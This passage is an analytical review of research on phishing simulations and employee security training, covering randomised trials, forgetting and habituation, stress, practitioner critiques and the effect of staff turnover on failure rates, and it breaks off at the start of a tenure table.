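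Protection fades gradually, so a forgetting curve is more realistic than a sharp cut-off. With sessions T months apart, the average share of the initial gain that people retain is (S/T)(1 − e^(−T/S)). If S is 5.5 months, they retain about 40% with yearly training, 61% with a session every six months and 77% with one every three. Even with the full gain, people are still far from immune to social engineering.

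Both calculations also assume that every session works equally well and that its effect lasts equally long. The field experiment that Luo presented at the University of Hong Kong suggests otherwise. It compared three schedules of embedded training among more than 8,000 employees over eight months, and widening the intervals gave the best long-term retention. The abstract calls the other two schedules "maintaining or expanding", though "expanding" is presumably a slip for "contracting". It gives neither the intervals nor the size of the advantage, so an employer could not copy the schedule or judge whether it is worth adopting.

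The direction of the result is still informative. If w were the same after every session, no schedule with the same number of sessions could protect people for more of the time than even spacing. Protection from sessions less than w apart would overlap, and moving sessions more than w apart would gain nothing. Widening intervals can protect people for more of the time only if earlier sessions make the protection from later ones last longer, as the spacing effect predicts for knowledge.

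Alertness may not build up in that way. An employer could therefore teach the content at widening intervals, perhaps after one month, three months and then six, and send brief warnings much more often. A warning takes seconds to read, but staff could get so used to frequent warnings that they ignore them. Lain and colleagues did not vary the frequency of their reminders, so their experiment doesn't show how frequent warnings need to be, or how frequent they can be before staff stop noticing them.

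## Do recurring phishing simulations make staff harder to fool?

Recurring phishing simulations probably make staff a little harder to fool, judging by trials that compared trained employees with an untrained control group. The trials' results range from a modest improvement to a slight deterioration. Companies that only track their failure rate over time can report much bigger gains, but a falling rate can have causes other than training.

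### Eight months at UC San Diego Health

The largest of these trials took place at UC San Diego Health, where the annual course seemed to make no difference to clicking. The hospital system randomly divided its 19,789 employees into five groups of just under 4,000 and sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month. It counted a click on the link as a failure.

In four of the groups, people who failed saw a training page. Each group's page was either static advice or an interactive exercise with questions, and either generic or adapted to the email they had just fallen for. People in the control group saw a "404" error page, as if the link were broken.

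Ho and colleagues found that the trained groups failed 1.7 percentage points less often, averaged over the ten lures. After adjusting for the lure, the month and each person's earlier failures, they estimated that the odds of failing were 9.5% lower in the trained groups (odds ratio 0.905, 95% confidence interval 0.863 to 0.950). The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. The table gives the failure rate for each lure, using a simple average of the four training groups.

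| Lure | Control group | Trained groups |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Benefits enrolment | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Docusign request | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code change | 30.0% | 27.1% |
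| Vacation policy change | 31.0% | 30.8% |

The choice of lure mattered far more than the training did. An attacker who switched from a fake benefits notice to a fake vacation policy would raise their success rate by more than 20 percentage points, many times the reduction from training. None of the four training formats was consistently the best.

The average difference of 1.7 points probably understates the training page's effect on the people who saw it. Embedded training reaches only those who fail, which was about 10% of staff in a typical exercise. The share who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth. If it rose steadily, on average about 30% of the people in the trained groups had already seen a training page when a new email arrived. If the whole difference came from them, their failure rate fell by roughly six points.

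That would be worthwhile for people who have failed a test, but it would not reach those who have yet to fail. Passing earlier tests did not reliably predict passing later ones. Hundreds of employees avoided seven simulated emails and clicked on the eighth.

Even the people who saw the page rarely read it. More than half of training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff completed only 24%. Depending on the format, 37% to 51% of sessions ended immediately, though browsers that block scripts may account for some of those.

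People who completed an interactive exercise had 19% lower odds of failing a later simulation than people who were offered one and did not finish it. Those who finished chose to do so, and may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues argue that if this were the whole explanation, people who completed a static page should also have done better, but they did not (odds ratio 1.059, 95% confidence interval 0.978 to 1.146).

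This argument is reasonable but not decisive. People could complete a static page by clicking a button at the bottom, but had to answer every question to complete the exercise. They completed the exercise in 16% to 24% of sessions, compared with 24% to 33% for the static pages. The people who finished the exercise were probably a more conscientious group, which could produce the same pattern without any learning.

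### Trials in other organisations

An earlier trial found that embedded training made staff more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) studied 14,733 employees of a large company whose businesses include logistics, finance and transport. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. If employees in a randomly chosen half entered login details or enabled the hidden code in an attachment, they saw a training page, which they did not have to read.

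The half of participants with training clicked 3,593 times, on about 6.1% of emails, while the half without clicked 3,087 times, on about 5.2%. Those with training also took the more dangerous step of giving up login details or enabling the code more often, 2,730 times compared with 2,155. More people clicked on more than one email with training (801) than without (647). Lain and colleagues had enough participants that these differences are very unlikely to be due to chance.

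The same research group got a better result in its six-week 2021 experiment, where far fewer trained employees than controls gave up login details to all three fake sites, although training did not significantly reduce clicking. Lain and colleagues suggest that the spacing of the emails could explain why studies disagree. If tests are far apart, the reminder may wear off before the next one.

In the three trials, training helped most when emails came every few weeks, helped a little when they came monthly, and did harm when they came about every two months. Frequency may not explain this pattern, because the trials differed in many other respects. Fading reminders also wouldn't explain the harm, since a reminder that wears off should leave people where they started.

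Ho and colleagues also describe an older randomised experiment, *Going Spear Phishing* by Caputo, Pfleeger and colleagues (2014), which used a static training page. Over three rounds of simulated phishing, failure rates did not differ significantly between the trained and untrained groups. Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, give the sample size as 1,359 employees.

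The most favourable controlled result still comes from Carnegie Mellon, where embedded training cut clicking by about 16 percentage points more than testing alone over four weeks. The study's volunteers were probably more willing to read an illustrated lesson than a nurse who has clicked on a link in between seeing patients.

Rozema and Davis studied an American financial technology company that required its employees to complete training before a simulated phishing test, and tracked whether they did. One group watched videos and took a quiz. Another did the same and then practised on example emails drawn from a library of about 20. A control group received no training until the study was over. Within three months of the training, each person received one simulated phishing email.

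The trained employees were slightly more likely than the controls to click (10.5% against 9.8%, p = 0.450) and to report the email (9.7% against 8.9%), but neither difference was significant.

The paper's title overstates what its data show. Only 462 of the 12,511 participants were controls. The standard formula for comparing two percentages gives a 95% confidence interval from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower with training to one about 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore cannot rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. It also tested a single course followed by a single email, so it is better evidence about training that staff have to finish than about recurring simulations.

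Rozema and Davis had rated each email as easy, medium or hard to recognise, and predicted that interactive training would help more with the easy ones. Instead, the effect of training was more than nine points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones. They say the overall interaction was not significant, although they report a p-value of 0.014, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. If the hard emails were spread evenly, only about 170 controls received one, so the pattern could easily disappear in a larger trial. It deserves a follow-up because, if it held up, it would be the paper's most useful result for anyone worried about well-made attacks.

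An early result from the same project did not hold up. In a poster, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, Rozema and Davis (2025) said that interactive training had increased reporting by 37% compared with the control group, based on about 4,000 participants at that stage. In the full trial, the corresponding increase was about 11%, from 8.9% to 9.9%, and was not significant.

Pooled studies do not settle whether recurring simulations make staff harder to fool. *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users* (Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg, 2024) combined 69 studies of security training in general. Training had a large effect on knowledge, attitudes and other predictors of behaviour (d = 1.02, where d is the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary). Its effect on behaviour itself was much smaller (d = 0.36), and the 95% confidence interval,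 −0.09 to 0.80, includes zero.

Prümmer and colleagues interpret this as "a clear inability of current training approaches to change behaviour". That is too strong, because the interval includes both no effect and a large effect. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *the way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, they last searched for studies in August 2023, before the results from UC San Diego Health and the financial technology company came out.

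The control groups in all of these trials also received simulated phishing, so the trials measure the effect of the lesson, not of the whole programme. If staff become more alert just because they know their employer sends fake phishing emails, trained and untrained groups would benefit equally, and comparing them would not show that benefit. To measure it, an employer would have to leave some staff out of the simulations for a year and then test everyone.

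### What a falling failure rate can hide

The most encouraging recent result comes from a European holding company with 20 subsidiaries. In *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025) followed more than 1,300 employees through 2024 and sent each up to ten simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicked on a link, downloaded a file or submitted information was immediately shown the signs they had missed, then had to complete a short course before resuming normal work.

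The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the compulsory training began, and averaged 4.2% over the last three months of the year. The study's strengths are that it lasted a year, the emails arrived during ordinary work, and nobody received the same one twice. It tested more than 1,000 people in January, so chance alone does not explain a fall of this size.

But the whole workforce was in the programme, so we don't know how the failure rate would have changed without it. Training may have contributed to the change over time, but so may changes in the lures, the season or the workforce, or other events that year.

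Lures alone could produce a bigger fall than this one. At UC San Diego Health they ranged from a 1.8% failure rate to 30.8%. Suppose that the hospital system had sent its control group the vacation policy email in January and the Outlook password email in December. It could have reported a 95% improvement among people it had taught nothing. As two of the hospital researchers put it, in slides for a security conference, "Whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate!" (Dameff and Mirian (2025), in *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, were arguing against punishing staff who fail.)

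The holding company's 31 templates varied just as much, with failure rates between 0% and 36%. Tóth and colleagues report that failures fell at a similar rate for every emotional and contextual cue they studied, such as fear, curiosity or an apparently internal sender. A simple shift from one kind of cue to another is therefore less likely to explain the decline.

It does not rule out a shift towards easier emails, because emails with the same cues could differ greatly in how hard they were to resist. Tóth and colleagues coded three emails identically, as impersonal, not urgent, apparently authoritative, from outside the company and appealing only to curiosity. Of the recipients, 7.2% fell for a request to sign a policy review, 1.8% for a Google Drive file awaiting approval, and 0.6% for an encrypted Outlook message.

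Summer holidays also lowered the failure rate, which reached its lowest point, 2.8%, in August. About a quarter of employees were away in any given week that summer, and almost everyone was away for one week in August. Employees who never opened a test email could not fail the test. Holidays don't explain the 4.2% rate in the autumn, but they make the improvement look steadier than it was. The arrival of new employees also moved the rate up and down.

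Even if training caused the fall, the simulations may not have caused all of it. Staff also had an annual online course with a test they had to pass, and the company held awareness sessions for everyone in June and October. Tóth and colleagues saw no significant short-term change after those sessions, but two sessions are too few to rule out an effect.

A control group accounts for all these problems, including ones nobody has thought of. If trained and untrained employees receive the same emails in the same months, an easily spotted lure or a holiday lowers the rate at which both groups are fooled, so the difference between the groups measures the effect of training. At Carnegie Mellon, subtracting the control group's improvement reduced the apparent benefit of training by a third.

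Some of the older favourable evidence has the same weakness. Ho and colleagues note that two earlier studies of real organisations reported falling failure rates without a true control group. They also describe *Measuring the Effectiveness of Embedded Phishing Exercises* (Siadati, Palka and colleagues, 2017), which covered eight months of results from 19,000 employees and used a statistical model in place of a control group. Siadati and colleagues concluded that training helped people recognise persuasive emails. Their model is better than a before-and-after comparison, but it can adjust only for recorded differences.

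### The 70% who did not fail again

Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of the people who failed once did not fail again, and they credit the immediate feedback. Their counts give a slightly lower figure. Of all employees, 64.5% never failed and 23% failed exactly once, so about 65% of the 35.5% who failed did so only once.

Either figure sounds like learning. But when failures are rare, most people who fail one test will pass the others anyway. Overall, 5.1% of the holding company's emails succeeded. Suppose that every employee receives ten emails, has a constant 5.1% chance of failing each one, and never learns anything:

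P(never fails) = 0.949¹⁰ ≈ 59%

P(fails exactly once) = 10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ ≈ 32%

About 41% of employees would then fail at least once, and 32% would fail exactly once. So 78% of those who fail would do so only once, even if nobody learned anything. That is higher than the 70% that Tóth and colleagues attribute to training.

The real employees repeated their mistakes more often than this. Some people are more likely to click than others, so the repeated mistakes don't mean the training backfired. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that university staff who clicked on one simulated email clicked on the next 20% of the time, against 9% for those who had not, and that lasting differences between people explained most of the gap.

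A second calculation allows for such differences by drawing each person's chance of failing from a beta distribution, a standard curve for probabilities that vary. The average chance stays at 5.1%, and the spread is just wide enough that 64.5% of people never fail. This calculation also assumes that nobody learns.

| | Never fail | Fail once | Fail twice or more | Share of those failing who do so only once |
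|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation: same chance for everyone, no learning | 59% | 32% | 9% | 78% |
| Calculation: different chances, no learning | 65% | 24% | 11% | 68% |
| Employees studied by Tóth and colleagues | 64.5% | 23% | 12.5% | 65% |

The second calculation comes close to the real result, so the 70% figure is not evidence of learning. Some people may still have learned, because some learning combined with larger differences between people could produce the same counts.

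Untrained employees are about as likely as trained ones to avoid failing a second time. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, 69% of the people who clicked did so only once, although half of the participants received no training. In the 2021 experiment by Lain and colleagues, 68.5% of the people in the control group who gave up their login details once did not do so again. The figure depends heavily on the lures. At UC San Diego Health, where four-fifths of the staff were in training groups but several lures were much harder to resist, only 54% of the people who failed did so just once.

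Tóth and colleagues go further in their conclusions, saying that employees who received the follow-up training were 70% less likely to repeat unsafe actions. Showing this would require comparing them with employees who failed a simulation but received no training, and the company had no such employees.

### Would compulsory training do better?

Tóth and colleagues fairly point out that staff in the disappointing trials could close the training page. When people abandon a lesson within ten seconds, the trial is a weak test of whether the lesson works. Lain and colleagues said in 2022 that they had not studied compulsory training, and the holding company's programme was an attempt to fill that gap.

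The little controlled evidence on the question is weak. In the 2021 experiment, people in the warning group who failed a second test had to go through the training page within a week. Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between them and people in the control group who had also failed at least twice. Their percentages imply that 2 of the 21 in the warning group failed all three tests, compared with 10 of the 40 in the control group. The difference favours compulsory training, but the numbers are far too small to show whether it helped. Anyone whose second failure came on the last email also had no test after the training.

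Ho and colleagues describe another attempt, by Gordon, Wright and colleagues (2019), at an American healthcare system. Employees who had failed at least five simulations had to take an intensive course, and they still failed more often than their colleagues in the next five tests. People who have failed five times would be expected to fail more than others whether or not the course helped, so the fair comparison would have been with employees who had failed as often but did not take it.

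The interactive exercise at UC San Diego Health gives a rough idea of how much training could plausibly help. If its whole 19% reduction in odds came from learning, and an employer could get the same benefit by making everyone finish, a failure rate of 10% would fall to about 8.2%. The fall at the holding company, from 8.5% to 4.2%, corresponds to a 53% reduction in odds. Compulsory training would have to work several times better than the best completed training at the hospital to produce all of that reduction. That is possible, but easier lures or some other change during the year probably account for part of the fall.

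The holding company could have found this out with little extra work. It had already divided its staff at random into 30 groups, to make it harder for colleagues to warn each other about the tests. Postponing the compulsory course for five of the groups until the end of the year would have given it about 200 untrained employees and about 2,000 test emails for comparison, enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. The financial technology company in Rozema and Davis' trial postponed training for its control group and still met its obligation to train everyone.

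## Do staff get used to simulations or learn the wrong lesson from them?

Repeated simulations may also do harm. In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees who saw a training page after failing a test later failed more often than those who saw no page. A common explanation is that staff "get used to" the tests, which could mean any of four things.

| Effect | What happens | What would show it |
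|---|---|---|
| Habituation | People pay less attention to a warning because they have seen it so often | Responses weaken with repetition, then recover after a break or when the warning looks different |
| Test recognition | People learn to spot their employer's simulations, but not other phishing | Failures fall on the usual simulations but not on real attacks or unfamiliar lures |
| False confidence | People who fail without consequences conclude that clicking is safe | A failure makes the same person more likely to fail again |
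| Fatigue or resentment | People tire of the tests or feel tricked | Staff stop cooperating, for example by reporting less or hiding mistakes |

Test recognition is the easiest to mistake for success, because it would lower the failure rate without making anyone safer.

### Habituation to warnings

The clearest evidence of habituation comes from phone warnings. In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues asked students to download and rank three Android apps every weekday for three weeks. Before each download, the app store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app whose permissions included charging their credit card, deleting their photos, recording them at any time or selling their browsing data. The analysis covers 102 students, who saw about five permission warnings a day.

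The students heeded 87% of the risky warnings at the start and 64% at the end. The figure fell to 55% among those whose warnings always looked the same, but only to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so some may have decided that the apps were safe, which would be false confidence rather than habituation. But both groups could have drawn that conclusion, so it doesn't explain the 21-point gap between them. The gap is good evidence that people stop noticing a warning that never changes.

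Breaks from warnings help a little. Vance and colleagues also scanned the brains of 15 people who looked at the same warnings repeatedly over five days. Activity in visual areas fell with repetition and partly recovered overnight. In the phone experiment, students were more careful after a day or more without a risky warning, although that result is significant only in a one-sided test (the two-sided p-value is about 0.06).

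Habituation to ordinary notifications can also carry over to security warnings, as it did in three experiments described in *The Fog of Warnings*. Making the warnings look or work differently reduced this effect.

Monthly simulations are much less frequent than five warnings a day, and employers usually change the lure, so staff have little chance to get used to the emails themselves. They could more easily get used to the training page. One employee whom Lain and colleagues interviewed after their 2021 experiment said that, the second time, seeing the picture of a fish on the page was enough. That employee had stopped reading the page but still received the reminder, which Lain and colleagues believe is the useful part. Frequent security bulletins in an unchanging format are closer than simulations to what Vance and colleagues tested.

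### Learning to recognise the employer's tests

An employer could check whether staff recognise its usual simulations as tests by also sending them imitation attacks that an outside team built in a different style. None of the trials in the previous section did this, so the evidence comes from what employees told researchers.

In *Simulated Stress* (2024), Schöps, Gutfleisch and colleagues studied a simulation at a manufacturing company with more than 16,000 employees. Four of the 21 people they interviewed had heard about it unofficially from colleagues. A survey respondent complained that the first person to notice a simulation tells the others, who then no longer need to be alert.

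When employees tip each other off about a simulation, the failure rate becomes a worse measure of how well individuals spot phishing, but a company needs those warnings in a real attack. Eight of the 21 interviewees thought staff should not discuss a simulation while it was running, because that would spoil the exercise. If employees apply the same rule to real phishing, the simulations will have taught them not to warn each other.

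Some of the employees Lain and colleagues interviewed believed that most phishing they saw at work was a test. One said they had never received a real phishing email there, and had failed two of the three simulations. Someone who assumes a suspicious message comes from the security team has little reason to worry about it.

### Does one click lead to another?

If a harmless failure makes people overconfident, clicking on one simulation should make them more likely to click on the next. Hydari and colleagues looked for this effect in records from a large research university, which sent 17 simulated phishing campaigns to 19,341 employees between June 2016 and February 2020. Employees clicked on about 12% of the 192,840 emails in the records and reported about 6%.

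Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next about twice as often as those who had not. This comparison does not show how the first click affected them, because the university measured clicks and also used them to trigger training. Everyone who clicked saw a training page and nobody else did, so comparing people who saw the page with people who did not means comparing those who had just fallen for a lure with those who had not. Each click also changed the employee's record and may have affected later clicks, which determined who saw another page.

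Hydari and colleagues dealt with the employee's changing record by giving some observations more weight than others. In simplified form, the weight for one campaign is:

weight = P(response, given job and campaign) / P(response, given job, campaign and past record)

Hydari and colleagues weighted their observations so that people who clicked and people who did not should have similar recorded histories. Suppose that people in a certain job have a 10% chance of clicking on a particular email. If an employee whose record raises that chance to 30% clicks, the observation counts for a third. If a colleague with a 5% chance clicks, it counts double. The researchers multiplied these weights across campaigns.

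Employees also differ in ways that their records don't fully capture. Some are more trusting, and some have jobs that require them to open messages from strangers. To account for these lasting differences, Hydari and colleagues used proxies for each person's tendency to click, including their response to their first simulation, their department and their job status.

| What the estimate adjusts for | Increase in the chance of clicking on the next email |
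|---|---|
| Neither past record nor lasting differences | 11.6 percentage points |
| Past record only | 9.8 points |
| Lasting differences only | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

The estimate that makes both adjustments (7.1 points) is higher than the one that adjusts only for lasting differences (1.4 points), probably because it still includes some of those differences. The model behind the 1.4-point estimate also allows for each employee's unexplained tendency to click, but standard software could not combine that feature with the weights used for the 7.1-point estimate. Hydari and colleagues treat the two figures as plausible lower and upper bounds.

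They conclude that most repeat clicking is due to lasting differences between employees rather than the effect of a recent failure. This conclusion depends on the lower figure, which is 88% smaller than the unadjusted increase, while the upper figure is only 39% smaller.

Another result points towards the lower end. Comparing each employee only with their own average gives an effect of −8.8 points, as if failing a test made people much more careful. Hydari and colleagues rightly reject this figure as a statistical artefact. If someone clicks on two of ten emails at random, then after a click, one of the other nine emails is a click (11%), but after an ignored email, two of the other nine are (22%). The method would therefore show an improvement of about 11 points even if nobody learned anything. The university's employees received ten emails each on average, and their measured improvement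 was slightly smaller than 11 points, which suggests a small harmful effect at most. This is only a rough check, because some employees received many more emails than others.

#### Similar lures and better pages

Hydari and colleagues then tested whether a click on one email had a larger effect on the chance of clicking on the next when the two emails were similar. They coded each email for five persuasion cues: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and an apparent connection to the university. They measured similarity as the number of cues two emails shared divided by the number that appeared in either. A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by 4.1 percentage points if the emails had no cues in common, and by 11.1 points if they had identical cues.

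This is the opposite of what we would expect if employees were learning to recognize tests, since those who had just failed one should find a similar one easier to spot. But it may not show that clicking did any harm. Someone who always reacts to urgent requests will click on two urgent emails in a row, even if the first click changes nothing. The model adjusts for a general tendency to click, but not for a lasting tendency to respond to one type of cue. Both figures also come from the model that produced the upper bound.

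The design of the training page seemed to make a large difference. When the page had none of the features that the researchers coded, a click raised the chance of another by 6.2 percentage points. The increase was 1.3 points if the page used what they call "emotion or heuristic framing", and 0.1 if it also encouraged people to report phishing. Marking up the suspicious parts of the email made the increase slightly larger.

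A page that explains how a message worked on the reader, and tells them how to report the next one, takes little effort to try. The evidence for it is weaker than it looks, because the university did not assign page designs at random. It used emotional framing only with lures that also appealed to curiosity, and people were less likely to click again after those lures anyway, so the page's apparent benefit may come from the email instead.

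### False confidence

Hydari and colleagues suggest that employees who click, see a friendly page and suffer no consequences come to think clicking is safe. They point out that a click raised the chance of another by 8.0 percentage points among people who spent 20 to 290 seconds on the page, and by 6.9 among those who left within ten seconds or let it time out. But people chose how long to stay, and some may have left the page open while doing something else. The interactive exercise at UC San Diego Health suggests the opposite, but that evidence has the same weakness.

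Everyone who clicked at the university saw a page, so its records cannot separate the effect of the page from the effect of clicking. Separating them requires some people to click and see no page, as in the control groups of the randomised trials. The 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues is consistent with the page emboldening people, whereas the trial at UC San Diego Health found that the page helped slightly.

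Interviews offer more direct evidence of what employees believed. One employee whom Lain and colleagues interviewed had thought the training page was "a specific feature that was developed by IT to protect us". Another was certain that two emails were malicious but opened them anyway. In *Employees’ Attitudes towards Phishing Simulations*, Schiller, Adamsky and colleagues (2024) studied a multinational company that had run simulations for more than a year, and also found that some employees felt protected by them.

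Failing a test does not seem to make people more confident in their own judgement. When Schöps and colleagues asked employees how well they could deal with phishing, those who had just clicked averaged 3.56 out of 5, compared with 4.10 for those who had reported the email. Eighteen people who clicked volunteered that it had undermined their confidence. But an employee who has lost confidence can still trust the company to catch the mistake. For people with access to model weights, misplaced trust in the company is more dangerous than overconfidence, because it gives them a reason not to report a click.

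### Stress, shame and approval

Schöps and colleagues surveyed 309 employees who had just clicked and 99 who had just reported the email. On a scale from 1 to 10, average stress was 5.40 among those who clicked and 3.39 among those who reported. Most of this gap seems to come from people feeling good about catching the email, rather than from stress about clicking. Those who clicked put their stress on an average working day at 5.50, close to how they felt after clicking, while those who reported put theirs at 4.81, well above how they felt just then. When asked directly, those who clicked said they felt only slightly more stressed than before.

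Individual reactions can be severe even when the average is mild. One person who clicked wrote that they now felt "worthless within the company". Reactions were stronger at a German university hospital. *Phishing Susceptibility and the (In-)Effectiveness of Common Anti-Phishing Interventions* (Tolsdorf, Langer and Lo Iacono, 2025) reports a survey of 530 staff there who had used a fake login prompt. Sixty per cent were at least moderately scared, 41% felt shame, 36% guilt and 25% hostility. The paper also mentions an earlier simulation at another European hospital, which ended early after staff and a union complained.

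Yet most employees in these studies approved of simulations. Of the 268 people whose written comments Schöps and colleagues could interpret, 84% considered the exercise effective. All 21 interviewees viewed it positively, and 11 wanted more frequent tests. Of the 757 employees Schiller and colleagues surveyed, 87% had a positive or very positive attitude. The survey found no evidence that staff felt attacked by their employer. Most of the 25 employees Lain and colleagues interviewed were also positive, and some were relieved to have made their mistake in a test.

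The people who agreed to take part may have been unusually well disposed towards simulations. Only 5.4% of those who clicked or reported at the manufacturing company completed the survey, and Lain and colleagues invited about 200 people for their 25 interviews. Even so, the approval is too widespread to fit the claim that simulations generally turn staff against the security team. It is also compatible with the hospital results, because a nurse can feel ashamed of clicking and still think the test worthwhile.

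The response to a failure probably matters more. CREST describes an experiment that compared a compulsory course, a short training message and a loss of pay. All three made people less susceptible to phishing. The course and the loss of pay also increased anxiety and mental workload and seemed less fair, and the course harmed performance on other tasks. The short message had none of these drawbacks. Even so, more than 90% of the organisations in an accompanying survey used sanctions.

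### What practitioners object to

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns employers against putting too much faith in simulations. According to its *Phishing attacks*, no training can teach people to spot every phishing email, and staff have to answer messages and click on links to do their jobs. Punishing people who fail "starts to resemble entrapment", and staff who fear for their jobs will not report mistakes. Celebrating a low failure rate may also discourage reporting, so the NCSC recommends counting reports as well. In ITPro's *Businesses are too often 'seduced' by the attractive lure of phishing tests*, an NCSC researcher identified only as Kate R makes the same point as Dameff and Mirian, that whoever chooses the lures can determine the result.

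Google's security team wants to abolish surprise tests, which Google has to run every year under FedRAMP, the US government's approval programme for cloud services. In *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024), the team complains that some tests require a company to let the fake emails past its normal filters. An attacker could use that exception if somebody forgets to remove it afterwards. The team says the tests also overload security staff with needless reports. At the manufacturing company, 3,034 employees reported the simulated emails. Google adds that employees resent being tricked and may then be less willing to help the security team.

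Google says there is no evidence that the tests reduce successful phishing attacks. That criticism is still fair, because the controlled trials counted failures on simulated emails, not real break-ins. The objection that the tests cause resentment is weaker, because many employees approve of them. But their approval doesn't show whether the tests make staff keep quiet after falling for a real attack, which is the NCSC's concern. None of these surveys compared how quickly people admit falling for a real attack at companies with and without simulations.

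Google proposes replacing phishing simulations with openly announced drills. The company sends an email that is labelled as a phishing exercise, explains what a real attack might ask for, and tells the recipient to report it. It then measures how many people do so and how quickly. This would avoid deception and let everyone practise reporting, not just those who fail a simulation. It wouldn't show whether anyone would notice an attack without being told, and Google gives no results from trying it.

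### Would fewer tests be better?

No study covered here isolates the effect of how often an employer tests its staff. Lain and colleagues left frequency to future research, and Hydari and colleagues call it an open question. Luo's field experiment in Hong Kong varied the pattern of intervals between training sessions, but it was not designed to compare frequent and infrequent testing.

The closest evidence is about on-screen messages. Vance and colleagues describe an experiment by Bravo-Lillo and others (2014) that showed people the same dialog box at one of four frequencies. Showing it more often cut the share who immediately noticed a change in its text to about a third. The experiment took place in a single session, so it is weak evidence about emails that arrive weeks apart.

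Hydari and colleagues warn that more frequent testing could backfire if the training page stays generic. But their results show what happens after a click, not the effect of an extra test. Most recipients don't click, and an extra test gives them a chance to practise reporting. At the university, 43% of people who reported one email also reported the next, compared with 4% of those who hadn't reported the first. Much of that gap probably also reflects lasting differences between people, so it doesn't show that practice makes people more likely to report.

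## What do staff turnover and onboarding do to a trained workforce?

Trained staff gradually leave, and their replacements have missed the earlier training. At the European holding company that Tóth and colleagues studied, most new employees arrived in two waves, one in May and one in late summer or early autumn. During these waves, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about 25% of the successful simulated attacks.

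Those two shares show roughly how much more often new employees failed. If they are a share s of the workforce and account for a share f of the failures, then:

relative failure rate = (f/s) ÷ ((1 − f)/(1 − s)) = (0.25/0.10) ÷ (0.75/0.90) = 3

A new employee was therefore at least three times as likely to fail as a colleague. If new employees were only 5% of the workforce, the ratio would be above six.

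The calculation assumes that both groups were at work to receive the emails. This isn't a problem for the May wave, but some staff may have been away on summer holidays during the second wave. If a quarter of the established staff were away and every new employee was at work, the ratio would drop to 2.25.

Tóth and colleagues give the 25% figure without the counts behind it. They say they could not analyse results by user characteristics because the data were collected anonymously, and they list length of service among the factors they did not control. The company sent roughly 1,100 simulated emails a month. At the average rate, employees would fall for about 55 of them, and a quarter of that is about 14. A gap this large is probably real, but its exact size is uncertain.

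Before these new employees could use internal systems, they had to complete an online security course and answer at least eight of ten multiple-choice questions correctly. Their colleagues repeated the same course once a year, so the people trained most recently failed most often. The new employees might have done even worse without the course, but it did not bring them level with their colleagues.

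A gap this wide also makes it more plausible that the annual course at UC San Diego Health had a modest benefit that was masked by the presence of new employees.

### Why new employees might fail more often

Established employees had more practice with the company's simulations, and some may have learned to recognise the tests. If so, the gap overstates how much more vulnerable new employees are to real attacks.

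New employees also get genuine requests from strangers in personnel, payroll and IT in their first weeks, before they can tell which forms the company really uses. One of the most successful lures at the holding company was an "HR Personal Information Update", which fooled 10.8% of recipients. Somebody who has just filled in a real form of that kind has little reason to question another. Tóth and colleagues don't break down the failures for each lure by length of service, so their results can't confirm this explanation.

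The two explanations call for different remedies. Extra simulations in the first few months would give people the practice they lack, but a person who doesn't know what is normal needs to see examples of genuine requests and have someone to ask about odd ones.

New employees may also be younger. In an email experiment at the University of Twente, Jan-Willem Bullée tried to get network credentials from almost 600 employees. The university reports that those with less than four years' service were more likely to become victims. According to CREST, age alone made no difference, but young employees with only a few years' service seemed the most vulnerable.

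Job type could explain part of this. Dutch universities usually employ PhD candidates for about four years, so the shorter-serving group probably included many of them, and they differ from long-serving administrators in many ways besides length of service.

Bullée reports an effect of length of service only for the email experiment, not for the phone calls or the requests for office keys. The phone and key experiments were smaller and could have missed an effect. Knowing an employer's usual emails may also help little when a stranger calls about a computer fault or asks for a key in person.

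In the 15-month trial by Lain and colleagues, employees aged 18 and 19 were the most likely to click on more than one simulated phishing email. Employees that young can't have worked there long, so this result doesn't separate age from inexperience with the employer either.

These findings make it likely that new employees are easier to fool by email. They don't show how long the extra risk lasts, because Tóth and colleagues don't define "new" and Bullée's cut-off was four years.

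### How much of the workforce is new?

Suppose that a company's headcount grows continuously at a rate g per year and that its staff leave at a rate a, whatever their length of service. The company has to replace the leavers and add to the total, so it hires at a rate of g + a times its current headcount. Of the people it hired τ years ago, a fraction e^(−aτ) are still there, and the company itself was smaller then by a factor of e^(−gτ). Adding up everyone hired since gives:

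share of staff with tenure below τ = 1 − e^(−(g + a)τ)

Growth and departures have the same effect in this formula. A company that keeps everyone but grows quickly has as many new employees as one that stays the same size but replaces people quickly.

Anthropic's growth is an extreme case. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), citing the company's registration filing, reports that Anthropic had roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Over those 21 months, g is 0.99, so the workforce multiplied by about 2.7 each year.

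The headcounts don't show how many people left, so the table uses a range of assumed leaving rates. Its last column also assumes that new hires fail three times as often as their colleagues during their first three months, and equally often after that. The factor of three comes from the holding company, but the three months is a guess.

| Company | g | a | Under three months' tenure | Under a year | Median tenure | Failures by people in their first three months |
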